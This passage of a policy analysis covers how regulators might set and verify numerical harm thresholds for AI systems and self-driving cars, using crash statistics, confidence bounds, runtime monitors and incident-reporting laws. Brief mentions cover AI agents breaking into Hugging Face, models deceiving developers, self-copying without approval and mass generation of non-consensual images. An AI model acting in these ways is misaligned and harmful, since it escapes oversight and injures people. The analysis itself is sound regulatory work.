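This is strong evidence that Waymo's cars injure fewer people than human drivers would in the places where they operate. It is weak evidence about other companies' cars, or about driving on icy roads or London's narrow streets. Waymo also changes its software often, and the total includes miles driven by versions no longer in use. The estimate is much more certain for injuries than for deaths, which are too rare to support a firm conclusion from the miles driven so far, as the next section explains.

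### A good average and bad driving

On 11 November 2026 California barred Waymo's driverless cars from its freeways, although Waymo said there had been no injuries or collisions. According to Fortune, several of the cars had driven into a stretch closed for construction, and one had tried to drive around highway patrol cars that were holding back traffic. Waymo then paused driverless freeway rides nationwide, for the second time that year, but continued to provide more than half a million rides a week on city streets. Carscoops reported that by the end of the month Waymo had also issued two safety recalls, one of which had no fix yet.

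California could not have foreseen this from the crash record. Waymo opened freeway rides to the public only in November 2025, so most of its 270 million miles came from city streets. Driving into a closed road also does not appear in injury counts until a car hits a worker. The state treated the behaviour as a precursor event and acted without calculating a rate. In Britain, the same behaviour would have gone against at least the principles on traffic law and emergency services.

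The ban may not have made travel safer overall. Some passengers will have made the same journeys in cars with human drivers, and a few more people may be injured as a result if Waymo's safety advantage is as large on freeways as on city streets. Nobody outside the company can easily check this, because the advantage on freeways alone is less well established. But construction workers and police officers rely on drivers to stay out of closed roads, and they had no say in whether to accept the risk of a car entering one.

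Philip Koopman, an engineer at Carnegie Mellon University, has long argued that a good average is not enough. In *How Safe Is Safe Enough?* (2022) and later work, he makes two objections that are easy to confuse.

A limit on total deaths doesn't account for who is killed. Suppose that over a certain distance human drivers kill 80 people inside cars and 20 pedestrians, while automated cars kill 20 people inside and 30 pedestrians. The automated cars would meet the limit because they halve total deaths, but they kill 50% more pedestrians, who gain nothing from the comfort of the ride. Koopman would not let a company shift risk onto vulnerable people in exchange for fewer total deaths.

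The other concerns how the car behaved on a particular occasion. A person who runs a red light and kills someone cannot escape blame by pointing to 30 years of safe driving, and Koopman thinks a company should not be able to either. He and the law professor William Widen have proposed that courts hold a "computer driver" to the same duty of care as a human one, and make the manufacturer liable for the computer's negligence. An injured person would need to show that a careful human would have driven better, without having to find the fault in the software.

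In October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco struck a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a robotaxi run by Cruise, a General Motors company. The robotaxi hit her, stopped, and then tried to pull over with her trapped underneath, dragging her about 20 feet. A careful driver would have found out where she was before moving the car. Even a good average safety record would not have excused Cruise for this failure, and California suspended the company's driverless permits within weeks.

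The main argument against demanding faultless driving is that it would lead to more deaths. *The Enemy of Good* (2017), by Nidhi Kalra and David Groves of the research organisation RAND, modelled the effects of allowing automated cars when they were only 10% safer than the average human driver, compared with waiting until they were 75% or 90% safer. Under most of its assumptions, allowing them earlier saved more lives, and the difference could reach hundreds of thousands over several decades. This result depends on the cars continuing to improve and the public continuing to use them. If a few shocking crashes persuaded people to reject the technology, much of the gain would disappear.

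Waymo also has data on shifted risk. In the study up to January 2025, crashes that injured pedestrians were 92% less frequent than for human drivers, and those that injured cyclists or motorcyclists were 82% less frequent. If those figures hold, its cars have made streets safer for vulnerable people as well as for passengers. A smaller group, such as wheelchair users, could still face a higher risk. Separate limits for each group, like the one for children in the pharmacy example, would deal with this part of the objection, although collecting enough data takes longer for smaller groups.

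The point about negligence is harder to answer with statistics, and some defenders of automated cars think the comparison with a human driver is unfair because machines make different mistakes. If the law penalizes a car for every mistake a person would have avoided, without crediting it for avoiding crashes a person would have caused, it could force a car off the road that is much safer overall. This argument has some merit when the penalty is a ban on the entire fleet. It is less convincing when the penalty is compensation for the injured person or an order to repair the fault, because a company with a very low crash rate can afford both.

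Individual mistakes also matter more in a fleet than among human drivers. If one person misreads a road closure, other drivers can still understand it, but cars that run the same software may all misread it in the same way. Because a single incident can be evidence about thousands of vehicles, there is reason to investigate it at once, as airlines investigate every engine shutdown, without waiting to see whether the average changes.

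Koopman's argument is compatible with a numerical limit, provided that meeting it does not excuse careless driving. Britain's Act can already accommodate both a limit and a standard of careful driving, since one of its aims concerns careful and competent drivers and the other concerns overall road safety. If ministers later adopt a limit on injuries per million miles, they could use it to measure overall safety and keep the ten principles for judging how a car drove in a particular situation.

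## How is a numerical threshold set, and how much data does it need?

To set a limit on a rate of harm, such as injuries per million miles, a regulator must decide how much risk to accept, which is a value judgement, and what evidence will show that a system meets the limit, which is mostly a statistical question.

### Kinds of threshold

Most thresholds that companies and governments now use for advanced AI do not limit harm directly. The definitions below follow *Survey on thresholds for advanced AI systems* (Schuett, Choi and colleagues, 2025).

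| Threshold | What it refers to | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Compute | Computing power used to train a model | 10²⁵ operations, which the EU AI Act uses to identify models with "systemic risk" |
| Capability | What a model can do, and the safeguards it then needs | Significant help to a novice making a biological weapon |
| Red line | An ability that is unacceptable whatever the safeguards | Copying itself without human approval |
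| Risk | Probability and severity of harm | One death per 10 million hours |

Only a risk threshold refers to the harm a regulator wants to prevent. In *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung (2024) give the example of a rule that an AI system must not add more than a set number of percentage points to the likelihood of cybercriminals causing a certain amount of damage. They consider such thresholds more principled than capability thresholds but harder to apply reliably. They advise companies to use risk thresholds when deciding where to set capability thresholds, and then to rely mainly on the capability thresholds until risk estimates improve.

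In practice, AI developers mostly skip the first step. At a 2024 summit in Seoul, 16 developers promised to set thresholds, and they mostly chose capability thresholds, according to *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026). The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, defends this choice in *Thresholds for Frontier AI Safety Frameworks*, arguing that capabilities are easier to measure and risk is currently hard to estimate. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) likewise found that few organisations had put risk thresholds into practice for AI. Data from systems in use could supply some of the missing estimates, at least for harms that happen often enough to count.

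### How much risk to accept

A regulator can set the limit relative to a comparator, such as pharmacies that work without the agent. Society already lives with that level of risk, so nobody has to defend a number from scratch. But the comparator may improve. *Driving to Safety*, a 2016 RAND report by Kalra and Paddock, reports that American road deaths fell from 1.73 per 100 million miles in 1994 to 1.09 in 2013. In 2013, a self-driving car that matched the drivers of 1994 would have killed almost 60% more people per mile than human drivers did.

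Many developers assess *marginal risk*, the difference a model makes to risk compared with some baseline. Ziosi and colleagues warn that shifting baselines can hide a rise in total risk. If the baseline is always the previous model, and each new model may be 10% riskier, ten releases can multiply the risk by about 2.6 even though every model complies. Comparing every model with a fixed, dated baseline prevents this.

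An absolute limit stays the same whatever anyone else does. Behrens and Özcan write in *Establishing AI Risk Thresholds* that the American nuclear regulator expects operators to show that the risk of damage to a reactor's core is below 1 in 10,000 per year, and the risk of a large radioactive release below 1 in a million. A hundred reactors exactly at the first limit would have one damaged core per century on average.

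That example also shows a weakness of limiting only the rate, because total harm still grows with the number of reactors. An AI agent that fails seriously once in 10 million tasks would cause about 36 serious failures a year at 7 million tasks a week, and 3,600 a year at a hundred times that volume. *Risk Tiers* (Caputo, Campos and colleagues, 2025) points out that the public bears the risk from all companies together. A regulator that cares about the total therefore has to revisit the rate as use grows. Borrowing figures from nuclear power or aviation is also risky. An OECD.AI article, also called *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, reports that participants at the AI Action Summit stressed how hard it would be to set similar probabilities for the most advanced AI.

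The limit can also depend on benefits and costs. Behrens and Özcan report that Britain's nuclear regulator mostly works this way. Under the ALARP principle ("as low as reasonably practicable"), operators must reduce risk until any further reduction would cost far more than it was worth. Suppose a second check in each pharmacy would cut wrong doses from 6 to 3 per million orders. A regulator might well require the check if it cost 20 cents an order, or about $67,000 for each wrong dose prevented, but might not if it cost $5 an order, or about $1.7 million for each one.

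Weighing benefits is harder for general-purpose AI. In one policy quoted in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, a company promises to consider both risks and benefits when deciding whether to release models below its "critical" threshold. The company would therefore judge the benefits of its own product, and those benefits may go to different people from the ones at risk. Caputo and colleagues think that benefits should count, but that nobody can yet measure them well enough for a good comparison.

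Experts have not agreed on how to set a numerical threshold. In autumn 2024, Schuett, Choi and colleagues asked 166 experts to rate statements from −2 (strongly disagree) to 2 (strongly agree). Setting risk thresholds by expert opinion averaged 0.63, copying other industries 0.61, and cost-benefit analysis 0.59. Inferring acceptable risk from everyday activities such as driving averaged −0.02. The experts agreed that risk thresholds should inform release decisions (1.22), but the statement that exceeding a threshold should automatically block a release averaged exactly 0, mainly because risk estimates are unreliable. The researchers did not ask whether thresholds were a good idea, so the survey may overstate support for them.

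Combining a ceiling with ALARP also had support. Risk above an upper limit is unacceptable, and risk below a lower limit needs no further precautions. Between the two, the company must keep reducing the risk unless the cost is grossly disproportionate to the reduction in risk. This would suit the pharmacy agent, whose ceiling could be the human error rate in a particular year. The company would still have to adopt cheap improvements after meeting it.

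### What a clean record proves

Suppose the regulator has chosen a limit and the system has not yet caused the harm in question. If failures occur independently at a constant rate λ, the probability of seeing none during an amount of exposure T is:

e^(−λT)

The Poisson distribution, the standard model for counts of rare events, gives this result. To find the highest rate that is still reasonably compatible with a clean record, we set the probability to 5%:

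e^(−λT) = 0.05, so λT = 3.0 and λ = 3 ÷ T

This is the 95% upper limit. If the true rate were 3 ÷ T or more, a record this clean would happen at most 5% of the time. The true rate may be far lower, but the record cannot show it. Turning the formula round gives the exposure a system needs, with no failures at all, to support a given limit:

| Limit | Exposure needed without a single event |
|---|---|
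| 6 wrong doses per million orders | 500,000 orders |
| 1 serious failure per 10 million AI tasks | 30 million tasks |
| 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles | 275 million miles |
| 10⁻⁷ deaths per hour (the EU's example for automated vehicles) | 30 million hours |
| 10⁻⁹ catastrophic failures per flight hour | 3 billion hours |

Under the EU's small-series scheme, 1,500 vehicles each running 3,000 hours a year would need almost seven years to complete 30 million hours. Kalra and Paddock calculated that 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would take 12.5 years to cover RAND's figure of 275 million miles. No company then had a fleet that large.

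Waymo has now driven about 270 million miles without a human at the wheel, but this is not enough to show whether its cars kill fewer people than human drivers do. At the 2013 national rate, human drivers would have caused only about three deaths over that distance, so even a record with no deaths would fall just short of the 95% standard. The national rate is also a poor benchmark for city streets.

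Software can build up exposure much faster. If 1% of the 700 million people who were using leading AI systems each week gave an agent one task a week, it would complete 30 million tasks in a little over four weeks. But it is hard to know that those tasks were free of failures, because an unreported failure looks the same as a success.

Setting separate limits for small groups increases the amount of data needed. If children account for 2% of the pharmacy agent's orders, the agent must process 25 million orders in total to collect 500,000 clean ones for children.

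The 95% confidence level in these calculations is also a policy choice. Kalra and Paddock note that carmakers sometimes accept 50% confidence for components. At that level, 64 million miles without a death would be enough to support a claim that the death rate is no higher than that of human drivers, while 99% confidence would require about 420 million. A higher level makes an unsafe system less likely to pass by luck, but it also delays safe systems.

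### What happens when failures occur

A system in wide use will eventually fail, and each failure raises the upper limit:

| Failures observed | 95% upper limit on the rate | Hours needed to support 10⁻⁷ per hour |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.0 ÷ T | 30 million |
| 1 | 4.7 ÷ T | 47 million |
| 2 | 6.3 ÷ T | 63 million |
| 5 | 10.5 ÷ T | 105 million |
| 10 | 17.0 ÷ T | 170 million |

For the pharmacy agent, 12 wrong doses in 3 million orders give an observed rate of 4 per million, below the limit of 6. But the upper confidence limit on the rate is 19.4 ÷ 3, or about 6.5 per million, so the data do not yet show with 95% confidence that the agent complies. If it kept the same rate for another 1.5 million orders, it would pass.

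Comparing a system with humans usually takes much more data. Kalra and Paddock asked three questions about cars with a death rate close to the human one:

| Question | Deaths | Reported injuries |
|---|---|---|
| How far must the cars drive without an event to show that they are no worse than the human rate? | 275 million miles | 3.9 million miles |
| How far must they drive to measure a rate equal to the human one to within 20%? | 8.8 billion miles | 125 million miles |
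| How far must they drive to show that they beat humans, if they are really 20% better? | 11 billion miles | 161 million miles |

The second row uses the rule that the margin of error on a count of x events is roughly 1.96 ÷ √x, so a margin of 20% requires 96 events. At 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles, the cars would have to drive 8.8 billion miles before 96 people died. In the third row, a fleet that really is 20% better has an 80% chance of passing the test. With only 5 billion miles, it would fail half the time.

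The number of miles needed depends heavily on the size of the improvement. Kalra and Paddock found that cars only 5% better than humans would need 215 billion miles to show it. Cars with an 80% lower death rate would need far fewer miles. In an exact version of the calculation, they have an 87% chance of passing after about 580 million miles, since they could have two deaths over that distance and still pass. These figures treat the human rate as known, but it is also an estimate, which increases the number of miles needed.

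Kalra and Paddock concluded that developers could not prove their cars safe by test-driving them before release. They called for regulation designed from the start to generate new knowledge, for instance through pilot studies, and to review that knowledge on a schedule and change the safety requirements accordingly. This is very close to a provisional standard.

### How the engine limit worked with so little data

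By these standards, the engine data behind ETOPS were thin. A fleet with five shutdowns in the 250,000 engine-hours normally required for approval would be exactly at the maximum permitted rate of 0.02 per 1,000 hours. But the 95% upper limit on the true rate would be 10.5 ÷ 250, or 0.042, about twice the permitted rate. The same five shutdowns could also come from a true rate as low as 0.008.

The FAA could have required 95% confidence that a fleet's true shutdown rate was within the limit, but that would have allowed at most one shutdown in 250,000 hours. A fleet with half the permitted rate would have met that requirement only 29% of the time. Instead, the FAA compared the observed rate (a *point estimate*) with the limit. This let good engines pass, but an engine with a true rate of 0.03 would also have had about a one in four chance of passing.

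The FAA could accept a point estimate because it also relied on investigations of every shutdown. An AI regulator could do the same when data are scarce, but it would need a comparable way to find and remove the causes of failure.

### What breaks the calculation

The formula assumes that the failure rate stays the same and that one failure doesn't make another more likely. Both assumptions are less likely to hold for AI than for jet engines.

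Companies change their models, which limits how much data each version can produce. Suppose an agent handles 7 million tasks a week and its developer updates it every two weeks. No version completes more than 14 million tasks, so even with no failures, the upper limit on its failure rate never falls below 2.1 per 10 million. The regulator could pool data from several versions, but then it might miss a bad update. If two versions each complete 10 million tasks without a failure and the third fails three times in 10 million, the pooled rate is exactly 1 per 10 million, but the version in use is failing at three times that rate.

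Most experts in Schuett, Choi and colleagues' survey wanted companies to check their systems against thresholds whenever they release a new version (1.30). But if every update restarts the count, a company can use an update to erase a bad record. An agent whose true failure rate is exactly at the limit has a 5% chance of completing 30 million tasks without a failure. If its developer can restart the count after each failure, the agent will get a clean run after about 20 attempts on average. The regulator should therefore fix the amount of exposure in advance and keep the failures of earlier versions on the record.

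The way people use a system also changes. If an agent fails once in 20 million routine tasks and once in a million unusual ones, and 5% of its tasks are unusual, it fails about once in 10 million tasks overall and just meets the limit. If people come to trust it and the unusual share rises to 30%, it fails more than three times as often, even though the software hasn't changed. Deliberate misuse is worse, because attackers look for inputs that make a system fail and then repeat them.

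The most serious problem is that copies of a model can all fail together. Suppose an agent performs a million tasks a day, and a hidden fault will make every task fail on a single day in the next ten years, perhaps when a drug database changes its format. Over the decade, about 1 task in 3,650 fails, which is more than 2,700 times the limit of 1 in 10 million. Yet the agent has a 99% chance of getting through its first 30 days, or 30 million tasks, without a failure.

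When a fault can affect many tasks at once, the evidence should be counted in days rather than tasks. By the rule of three, 30 days without such a fault support only the claim that it occurs on at most one day in ten (3 ÷ 30 = 0.1). Showing that it occurs less than once in ten years would take 30 years without one. A high volume of tasks therefore gives good evidence about scattered errors but very little about faults that affect many tasks together. For those, the regulator needs evidence from a wide range of conditions, and it can limit the damage by requiring companies to release updates to a small share of users first.

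### Ways to need less data

Bayesian methods let the regulator use what it already knows. It starts with a *prior*, a set of possible failure rates weighted by how plausible each one is before the new data arrive. New data then shift the weights towards the rates that predicted them best. With one common form of prior, the calculation for a clean record becomes very simple:

95% upper limit = 3 ÷ (B + T)

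B is the number of clean tasks that the prior knowledge is worth. Suppose a new version closely resembles an old one with a good record, and the regulator values that record at 20 million clean tasks. The new version needs only 10 million clean tasks of its own to support a limit of 1 in 10 million. If the regulator thinks the resemblance is weak and values the record at 2 million, the new version needs 28 million.

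This is a sensible way to handle updates because it uses the old record while allowing for changes between versions. But the reduction in required data comes entirely from B, which is a judgement about how similar the versions are. If the developer persuades the regulator to set B at 30 million, the new version meets the limit before it has done any work. The regulator should publish the prior and show how the result changes under a more sceptical prior.

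A regulator can also save data by counting precursor events. About 200 in every million of the pharmacy agent's orders contain a wrong dose, and pharmacists miss 2% of these, so 4 per million reach patients. To measure that final rate directly to within 20%, the regulator would have to observe 96 wrong doses reaching patients, which would take 24 million orders. It could get the same precision by measuring the agent's error rate on about 960,000 monitored orders and the pharmacists' miss rate in a trial with 9,600 planted errors. The trial would harm nobody if staff removed the planted errors before any medicine left the pharmacy.

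This still assumes that pharmacists catch real errors as often as planted ones, and the regulator would have to repeat the trial periodically in case the pharmacists grow less careful.

For cyberattacks, Caputo and colleagues expect minor harms to appear before major ones, since AI systems will be able to exploit weak targets before well-defended ones. Existing reporting systems would pick up many of the smaller attacks, which would help forecasters estimate the larger risk. This expectation is reasonable if abilities improve gradually, but a sudden jump would leave little time to learn from small attacks.

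### Two proposals from 2026

Levy and Perl's statistical test is run before release, so it would avoid the wait for data from use. The test makes small random changes to a system's inputs. The developer estimates the failure rate under these changes for each input in a sample that the system classifies correctly, averages the rates, and adds a margin for sampling error using Hoeffding's inequality. The system passes if the total is within the authority's limit.

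The case study is a camera system that brakes automatically for pedestrians, with a limit of 10⁻⁹ failures per hour. Levy and Perl divide this limit into a "risk budget" for glare, scratches on the lens and electronic noise. For each condition, they multiply the probability of failure by how often the car will meet it, and the sum of these products must stay within the limit. The budget shows engineers which condition contributes most to the risk.

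But the study reports no measured failure rate and no number of images, and Levy and Perl present it as a proof of concept. They write that Hoeffding's inequality lets a developer calculate the necessary sample in advance. For a margin of 10⁻⁹ at 99% confidence, the calculation is:

4.6 ÷ (2 × (10⁻⁹)²) = 2.3 × 10¹⁸ images

A computer testing a billion images per second would need 73 years. At this limit, the inequality would rule out every system. Levy and Perl acknowledge that it is very conservative and may lead developers to abandon systems that are safe enough.

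The estimate for each image also has problems. In a test on language models, the method's results were within 0.17 percentage points of the true figures. An error of that size is small for a system that gives stable answers about 94% of the time, but it is more than a million times larger than 10⁻⁹. The developer also samples only images that the system classifies correctly, so the estimate leaves out pedestrians the system misses under normal conditions. The case study does not explain how to convert a probability per image into a rate per hour.

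The method could still be useful for much looser limits, such as one failure in a hundred, and for checking updates. A developer can rerun the same test on each new version without waiting for new users, and Levy and Perl would require this after any material change. Rerunning it could catch an update that made the system less stable, but could not replace counting harms.

Banerjee and Raju (2026), in *CENTRY*, propose to estimate risk continuously while a system is in use. They define risk as expected harm, the sum of each possible outcome's probability multiplied by its severity, and divide it between the system's training data, its hardware and its model. Each part has a budget. The monitoring software sees only what goes into the system and what comes out, and it works in a repeating cycle:

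1. It predicts the next interaction and measures how far the real one differs from the prediction, a quantity called "surprise".
2. It infers which hidden problem with the data, hardware or model could explain the difference.
3. It updates its estimates by Bayesian methods and makes a new prediction.

If the estimated risk for one part gets too high, the software can intervene, for example by restricting which model the system uses. The aim is to keep every part within its risk budget for a set period with high probability. For the pharmacy agent, the monitor might detect that doses for one drug had changed after an update and switch back to the earlier version before injury counts were available.

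Surprise alone does not show whether behaviour is harmful, however. A flu outbreak would produce unusual but correct orders, while an agent that had made the same mistake since its first day would look normal. To distinguish harmful behaviour from harmless behaviour, the monitor needs a database of past cases in which investigators have established the cause. Banerjee and Raju expect this database to be small at first. They sensibly don't count the monitor's own guesses as confirmed cases until other evidence supports them. They also accept that behaviour alone may not show which part of a system is responsible.

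Banerjee and Raju provide an illustrative example and mathematical guarantees, but the guarantees depend on conditions that a regulator would have to check. One is that the monitor's probabilities are accurate, so that when it estimates a 1% chance of exceeding a budget, the budget is exceeded about 1% of the time. A regulator could check this within weeks for a common error, but for a harm that occurs once in 10 million tasks, the check would need about as much data as measuring the harm directly.

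CENTRY is therefore more promising for detecting that a system exceeds a limit than for proving that it meets one. Banerjee and Raju describe a related method, prediction-powered risk monitoring, that combines a small number of checked results with many machine-generated labels. It calculates a lower bound on the current risk that stays valid however often someone looks at it. If that bound rises above the permitted rate, the regulator has good reason to act. A low bound doesn't show that the system is safe, because the true risk could still be much higher.

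## Can AI incident reports supply the data?

A regulator can learn from incident reports how an AI system fails, but rarely how often. To calculate a failure rate, the regulator needs a nearly complete count of failures and a count of uses. The main AI reporting laws require companies to report only their most serious failures, and none requires them to report how much people used the system.

### A minimum dataset

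To set a limit on wrong doses per million orders, the medicines authority would need at least these data on the pharmacy agent:

| Field | Entry for the pharmacy agent | Why the authority needs it |
|---|---|---|
| Event | Wrong dose on the order list, or wrong dose that reached a patient | Two inspectors must count the same things |
| Dates | When the error happened and when someone noticed | An error found in May may belong to March's rate |
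| Severity | No injury, temporary injury, hospital treatment or death | Twelve harmless errors are not twelve deaths |
| People affected | How many, and whether adults or children | Separate limits need separate counts |
| Version | Model, software and settings in use that day | An update can change the error rate |
| Use | Repeat prescription or something else | Harder work produces more errors |
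| Cause | Suspected or confirmed, with one fault number for all errors that share it | One fault can affect thousands of orders |
| Source | Pharmacist, patient, automatic monitor or audit | Errors that only patients find point to a gap in monitoring |
| Exposure | All orders that month, split by version, use and age group | This is the denominator |
| Completeness | Estimated share of events that reach the authority | The authority must correct for missing reports |

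The company would send the exposure figures every month, including months without an incident. The authority would have to estimate for itself how complete the incident reports are, because a company cannot count errors it never hears about.

*Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026) proposes a reporting template with many of these fields. It includes the model's version, the suspected causes, and the dates when the incident began, was discovered and ended. Reporters mark each date as known, estimated or unknown. An ID links the first report to later ones, which helps because early accounts of an incident are often wrong. The template records how many users an incident affected but not how many people used the system, so the completed forms alone aren't enough to calculate a rate.

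Defining an incident is hard. Sidhu and colleagues list as an open problem whether a recurring failure is one incident or many. Suppose a fault makes the agent double the dose of one drug in 400 orders in a single morning. An engineer looking for the cause has one problem to solve, but the authority has to count all 400 errors against a limit on wrong doses per million orders. If the reports share a fault number, the authority can count each wrong dose and still group them under one fault.

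People can classify incidents consistently if the records are good. In *An Empirical Study of Production Incidents in Generative AI Cloud Services*, Chen, Yan and colleagues (2025) had two researchers independently sort serious incidents at Microsoft by symptom, cause and remedy. Their agreement was about 0.9 on Cohen's kappa, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. But the two researchers had engineers' detailed notes and discussed their disagreements over several rounds, and the reported figure came from the best round. Officials in two countries, each reading a one-paragraph report, would probably agree much less often.

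### What the laws require

| Scheme | What a company must report | Deadline | Recipient | Near misses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 73 (high-risk systems) | Death or serious harm to health, property or the environment; serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure; breaches of fundamental-rights law | 2 days for infrastructure, 10 for a death, 15 otherwise | National market authority, or the EU's AI Office for some systems | No |
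| EU code of practice (most capable general-purpose models) | Similar harms, plus serious cybersecurity breaches | 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm | AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities | Only as background to a serious incident |
| California's SB 53 | Catastrophic harm; injury or death from stolen model weights or loss of control; some deception of the developer by a model | 15 days, or 24 hours if death or serious injury is imminent | Office of Emergency Services, or a suitable authority in urgent cases | Only the deception clause |
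| New York's amended RAISE Act (from January 2027) | Same definition as California | 72 hours | Office within the Department of Financial Services | Only the deception clause |
| OECD common reporting framework | Voluntary: harm to people, infrastructure, rights, property or the environment | None | Any authority that adopts it | Outside its definition of an incident |

None of these schemes requires a count of uses. A California report, for instance, needs only the date, the reasons the event qualifies, a short description, and whether it involved the company's internal use of the model.

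In the pharmacy example, the agent listed 600 wrong doses in 3 million orders, and 12 reached patients. If two of those patients needed hospital treatment and Article 73 covered the agent, the authority would probably receive two reports. It would not learn about the 588 errors that pharmacists caught or the total number of orders.

Sources seem to conflict on whether Article 73 has taken effect. artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 73* gives a starting date of 2 August 2026, but the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline updated in October 2026, puts the rules for high-risk systems at December 2027 and August 2028. Holistic AI's *Article 113*, which reproduces the amended list of dates, explains the conflict. The Digital Omnibus postponed only the first three sections of Chapter III, so Articles 72 and 73, which are in Chapter IX, have applied since August 2026. But they bind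 only providers of high-risk systems, and one of the postponed sections defines those systems. The duty therefore probably exists but covers almost nobody until December 2027, although the law does not say so directly.

Article 72 comes closest to requiring exposure data. Providers must collect and analyse data on how a high-risk system performs throughout its life, which would be hard to do without counting uses. But the company keeps the data unless an authority asks for them. The original Act required the European Commission to impose a common template for companies' monitoring plans. In the Omnibus, the European Union replaced this with guidance and a voluntary template, due by 2 September 2027, so that companies could tailor monitoring to their own organisation. This will spare some companies pointless paperwork, but two makers of pharmacy agents may count orders differently, which would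 make their error rates impossible to compare.

The incident reports themselves may be more uniform. The European Commission has published a draft template for Article 73 and wants it to align with the OECD's framework. According to Sidhu and colleagues, the Commission's draft records the product down to its software version, but includes only simple questions about the cause and leaves the full explanation to a final report. The OECD's form has more detailed categories of cause, such as misuse or overreliance on the system. A regulator would want both the Commission's software version field and the OECD's categories of cause.

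Providers of the most capable general-purpose models have had a separate duty to report incidents since August 2025, which the code of practice spells out. It is also unclear which incidents this duty covers. *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* (Herbosch, 2026) argues that the July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents was reportable under the Act but that future incidents may not be. The Commission can also ask companies about safety incidents directly, and it has questioned OpenAI and Anthropic, according to *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026).

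### What the triggers miss

Gomez, Harré and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-testing AI incident escalation*, examined which events such rules would catch. They wrote an eight-step procedure for deciding whether an incident needs international attention, tried it on ten cases, and compared it with EU and California law. Both mostly require reports only after harm is confirmed. A developer that sees its model help someone with a weapon may therefore have nothing to report, because it could not see any resulting injury.

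The laws also assess incidents one at a time. According to Gomez and colleagues, the chatbot Grok produced up to about 6,700 non-consensual sexualised images an hour. Each image might count as a moderate harm, but the total harm was severe. EU financial regulation handles this better because it requires banks to add together computer failures that share a root cause. It also has intermediate triggers, such as a failure that affects more than 100,000 clients or lasts over 24 hours. By contrast, a breach that distressed 10,000 people would fall well below California's threshold for a catastrophe.

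Gomez and colleagues chose their ten cases to cover particular dangers and judged the results themselves, so the exercise cannot show what share of real incidents the laws would miss. It does identify kinds of harm that the laws would always miss.

### Who notices a failure

Companies can report only the incidents they detect. Chen and colleagues analysed incidents in Microsoft's generative AI cloud services from June 2020 to February 2024. People, including engineers and customers, reported 38.3% of them, and automatic monitors found the rest. In Microsoft's other cloud services, people reported only 13.7%. The monitors for generative AI also had a higher false alarm rate, 11% compared with 3.8%.

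Sidhu and colleagues reasonably cite the 38.3% as a sign of systemic gaps in automatic detection, but readers can infer little about injuries from it. Among the serious incidents that Chen and colleagues examined closely, half involved slow or degraded service and more than a third were failed deployments. Only 14.5% involved invalid output from the model, the closest category to a wrong dose. Users often had to report these incidents because Microsoft had adapted many of its monitors from services that do not generate text.

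The share of failures reported by people may also have fallen since 2024. Almost half of the services were still in development or preview, and their monitoring may have improved as they matured. The study also doesn't include failures that neither people nor monitors noticed. If monitors found 60 failures, people reported 40 and another 900 went unnoticed, the calculated human share would still be 40%.

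### Why a rising count does not show a rising rate

Public databases of AI incidents rely mostly on the press. The OECD's AI Incidents Monitor searches reputable media for reports of harm. The AI Incident Database and AIAAIC, a similar collection, also accept submissions from the public. The AI Incident Database ranks contributors on a leaderboard to encourage more submissions.

An event enters an incident database only if someone notices the harm and connects it with AI, a journalist or contributor finds it worth writing about, and the database's editors accept it. Suppose people notice a fifth of harmful events and connect half of those with AI, and the press covers one in 20 of the events they connect. The database will then contain at most 0.5% of all harmful events. An event is also more likely to be included if it involves a death, a famous company or strange behaviour than if a pharmacy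 sent someone the wrong blood-pressure pills.

The databases also define incidents differently. The AI Incident Database includes alleged harms and near harms, while the OECD counts only harm that has happened, so their totals for the same year are not comparable. Sidhu and colleagues add that nobody has applied one classification to the whole AI Incident Database, which makes it hard to tell whether its incidents are becoming more serious.

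The number of reported incidents is a product of three things:

reported incidents = exposure × true rate of harm × share reported

If reports rise from 100 to 300 while use grows fivefold and the share reported stays the same, the rate of harm has fallen by 40%. In Microsoft's records, Chen and colleagues found that generative AI incidents rose nearly tenfold from the GPT-3.5 period to the period after GPT-4 appeared in March 2023. They attribute the rise to the millions of new users. Microsoft did not publish the number of requests, so nobody outside the company can tell whether the service became less reliable.

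Researchers can still use the databases to find new kinds of failure and to check whether companies foresaw the harms that occurred. But the databases are a poor basis for setting a limit, because exposure and the share of incidents reported are both unknown.

### How much under-reporting distorts a rate

If only some events reach the authority, then:

true rate = reported rate ÷ share reported

When 5% of events reach the authority, the true rate is 20 times the reported one. The pharmacy agent's 4 wrong doses per million orders would appear as 0.2 per million, far below a limit of 6. The number of orders without a report needed to support that limit would also rise from 500,000 to 10 million.

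A better reporting system can then make a safer product look more dangerous:

| | Year 1 | Year 2 |
|---|---|---|
| True rate of wrong doses per million orders | 4 | 2 |
| Share reported | 5% | 50% |
| Reported rate per million orders | 0.2 | 1.0 |

The agent has become twice as safe, but its reported incident rate has risen fivefold. If the law automatically tightened the limit in response, it would penalize the company for honest reporting.

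If the authority knew that only 5% of incidents were reported, it could multiply the reported rate by 20, but it usually doesn't know the share. The best evidence on underreporting comes from medicine. Lorna Hazell and Saad Shakir, in *Under-Reporting of Adverse Drug Reactions* (2006), reviewed 37 studies that compared reports of side effects with more thorough searches. In the median study, 94% of side effects went unreported, so the true number was about 17 times the reported one. In the middle half of the studies, the unreported share ranged from 82% to 98%, so the multiplier ranged from about 6 to 50. Serious side effects were reported somewhat more often, but in studies of serious side effects from particular drugs, doctors still typically failed to report 85%.

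These studies concern doctors and patients, not AI companies with automatic logs. Reporting of AI incidents could be more complete where a computer can recognise the failure, and less complete where a user doesn't know that AI was involved. But the range of the studies' results is a reason not to apply one correction factor to every product.

Changes to reporting rules can also change the count. In 2021 NHTSA ordered companies to report crashes involving automated driving and driver-assistance systems. In June 2025 it relaxed the order, giving companies five days instead of one to report the most serious crashes and no longer requiring them to report a driver-assistance crash merely because a vehicle was towed away. A drop in driver-assistance reports after that date would not necessarily mean the roads were safer.

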